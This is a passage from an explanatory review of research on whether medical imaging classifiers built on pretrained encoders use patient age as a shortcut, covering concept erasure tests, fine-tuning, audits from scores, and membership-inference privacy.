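| Glaucoma, RETFound | 0 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
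| Glaucoma, RETFound | 0.25 | 0.081 | 0.004 |
| Glaucoma, RETFound | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.007 |
| Enlarged heart, DINOv2-L | 0 | 0.023 | 0.000 |
| Enlarged heart, DINOv2-L | 0.25 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Enlarged heart, DINOv2-L | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 |

The excess loss grew with the shift but was much smaller than the loss on all patients. Sharma attributes this to the retrained classifier rebuilding much of the erased signal from correlated directions.

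The third check was for false alarms. To simulate a pure shortcut, Sharma created artificial disease labels that depended on real age and on an unrelated direction, and ran six trials per encoder. The test never indicated overlap for RETFound, but for DINOv2 it falsely indicated overlap in three of the six trials, with excess losses of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore takes 0.005 as the smallest excess loss the test can resolve.

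This limit matters most for the retinal results. The quarter-deviation shift added 0.059 to RETFound's loss on all patients, as much as its entire loss on PAPILA, but produced an excess loss of only 0.004. Shared biology could therefore cause a large loss on retinal images without the matched test detecting it. The chest X-ray conclusion for enlarged hearts is firmer, because the same shift produced an excess loss of 0.010 there and the actual excess loss was 0.0002.

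### Encoding does not predict reliance

The amount of age information in an encoder did not predict how much performance its glaucoma classifier lost. On PAPILA, linear probes explained 65% of the variation in age from RETFound's activations and 34% from DINOv2's, but DINOv2's classifier lost more performance. On ODIR-5K, DINOv2's classifier lost the least.

The results of Kim and colleagues on chest X-rays suggest that how strongly an attribute and a finding occur together in the hospital's records is a better predictor of how much the AUROC falls when the attribute is removed. The strength of this association, measured with odds ratios, explained about half of the variation in the drop. Removing age lowered the AUROC by 0.012 on average, and removing race by only 0.0015, although probes distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.83. The ranking of attributes was nearly the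 same in all six encoders.

Both studies trained new classifiers, and a classifier learns to use an attribute only if it helps predict the training labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that auditors use local odds ratios to decide which attributes to check first. But a high odds ratio can reflect either a shortcut or shared biology. Heart failure, which had the largest effect in their study, can cause fluid around the lungs.

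### Age after linear erasure

After Sharma applied linear erasure of age and sex to the retinal encoders' activations, linear probes could no longer tell whether a patient was 60 or older, but a small neural network still could. For RETFound on ODIR-5K, the small network's AUROC was 0.722 before erasure, 0.715 after the projection and 0.721 after LEACE. On PAPILA, the figures were 0.896, 0.801 and 0.774.

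Because ages were split at 60, the projection also removed only the average difference between the two age groups on PAPILA, and a linear regression could still explain 9–19% of the variation in exact age. LEACE, which Sharma fitted to age in years, reduced this to zero.

The disease classifiers in the main tests were linear, so the surviving information matters less for those results than for a hospital that erases age and then trains a neural network on the activations. Sharma recommends checking the erasure with a probe at least as flexible as the model that will use the activations.

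### The effect of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained encoder, meaning they continue training it on their own diagnostic task. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 layers on each retinal collection, with three random seeds. The table gives the range across seeds. The age correlation is the correlation between glaucoma score and age among eyes without glaucoma.

| Collection | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
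|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | AUROC, all eyes | 0.826 | 0.827–0.837 |
| PAPILA | Drop in AUROC on age-matched eyes | 0.042 | 0.097–0.111 |
| PAPILA | Age correlation | 0.26 | 0.47–0.50 |
| ODIR-5K | AUROC, all eyes | 0.827 | 0.910–0.912 |
| ODIR-5K | Drop in AUROC on age-matched eyes | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| ODIR-5K | Age correlation | 0.11 | 0.15 |

On PAPILA, the overall AUROC hardly changed, but the model became worse at telling healthy from diseased eyes of the same age. A developer who checked only the overall AUROC and the erasure loss would have missed this. The erasure loss in RETFound's last layer was 0.044 before fine-tuning and 0.040–0.041 afterwards.

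On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved the model just as much on age-matched eyes. PAPILA is smaller and has a larger age gap, so the comparison can't show which difference made the model rely more on age. Sharma also tried only one fine-tuning method. The results are still a good reason to repeat an audit after fine-tuning.

### Auditing from scores alone

An outside auditor may receive a model's scores without access to its activations. Sharma proposes two checks for this situation, both used in the fine-tuning experiment. One is the correlation between score and age among patients without the disease. The other is the difference

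D = AUROC(all patients) − AUROC(matched patients),

which shows how much of the model's apparent accuracy comes from age differences between diseased and healthy patients.

Before fine-tuning, the age correlation was 0.26–0.30 on PAPILA and 0.07–0.11 on ODIR-5K, consistent with PAPILA's larger erasure losses. Sharma also compared the ten healthy PAPILA eyes that had the highest glaucoma scores with the ten that had the lowest. The high-scoring group was on average 15 years older, but the two groups had similar estimated cup-to-disc ratios, a measure of the optic disc that doctors use to assess glaucoma. This is consistent with the model using age as a shortcut, though ten eyes per group are too few to rule out a difference in the discs.

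A model's scores can correlate with age among healthy patients even when the model isn't using a shortcut. If ageing makes a healthy optic disc look more like one with glaucoma, a model that uses only the disc will also give older patients higher scores. Sharma therefore uses these checks to detect whether scores depend on age, and the matched erasure test to look for the source of that dependence.

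### Frozen features and finished models

Sharma mainly tests new classifiers fitted to an encoder's frozen features. Even for the fine-tuned models, the erasure results come from newly trained classifiers. They therefore show whether training on a task can lead a classifier to use a shortcut, but not whether the finished model a hospital uses relies on it.

The matched test can't be applied unchanged to a finished model, because it relies on retraining to make the shortcut disappear. In the example with x and z, suppose the original classifier keeps adding the two coordinates. If x was a shortcut, it is only noise among patients of the same age, so erasing it raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76. If glaucoma itself changes x, erasing x lowers the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.76. In a finished model, the sign of a shortcut is therefore an improvement after erasure. A test on a real model would also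 need the usual nulls, because damage from the ablation could hide the improvement.

Other limits come from the data. Sharma took the labels for ODIR-5K and the chest X-rays from text, so some are likely to be wrong, and did not match patients on hospital or equipment. If older patients were imaged more often on a particular machine, the age direction could partly reflect that machine. The NIH X-rays were also among RAD-DINO's training images. The test erased only age and sex, so it did not measure reliance on race.

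### Erasure, missed diagnoses and privacy

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, asked whether erasing demographic information makes chest X-ray models fairer and whether it protects patients' privacy. They sampled 15,000 patients each from CheXpert and the NIH collection, passed their X-rays through pretrained encoders, and trained small classifiers on the activations.

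Askari and Golnari use "leakage" to mean that an attacker can work out from a model's outputs whether a patient was in its training data, which is called *membership inference*. This differs from the conditional attribute leakage that He and colleagues studied, where the activations reveal a property of the patient. To measure membership leakage, Askari and Golnari trained 200 classifiers per set-up, each on a random half of the patients, and tested how well the scores separated patients in that half from the rest.

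They then used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together from the CheXpert activations, and retrained the classifiers. Leakage barely changed. For a neural network on RAD-DINO's activations, the attacker's AUROC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after. A linear classifier on the same activations leaked much less, with an attacker AUROC of 0.694, and diagnosed equally well. Leakage depended on the classifier's size, how long it was trained, and how unusual the patient was.

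Erasure did change how often the models missed disease. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the neural networks wrongly predicted "no finding" for each group than for the comparison group. The comparison group is the largest age group for age and White patients for race. BiomedCLIP is an encoder trained on biomedical images and text.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
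|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

The models had apparently treated youth as a sign of health, and erasing age weakened this. For patients aged 80 and over, however, BiomedCLIP's gap relative to the comparison group went from −2.7 points to +3.5 points. The confidence interval for the change in BiomedCLIP's racial gap included zero. Erasure also lowered diagnostic AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

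These results are less certain than the privacy ones. The intervals come from only three random seeds, and Askari and Golnari did not compare LEACE with erasing random or shuffled directions. They also fitted LEACE to all the patients, including those in the test set, so it might work less well on new ones. Even so, a small neural network could predict sex from RAD-DINO's activations after erasure, with an AUROC of 0.994.

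Kim and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but the two findings can both be true. They removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age from their encoders' activations, and the differences in AUROC between age groups and between the sexes stayed almost the same. Removing race changed the average AUROC gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. However, lowering all young patients' "no finding" scores by the same amount would reduce the number of missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold without changing the AUROC within that group.
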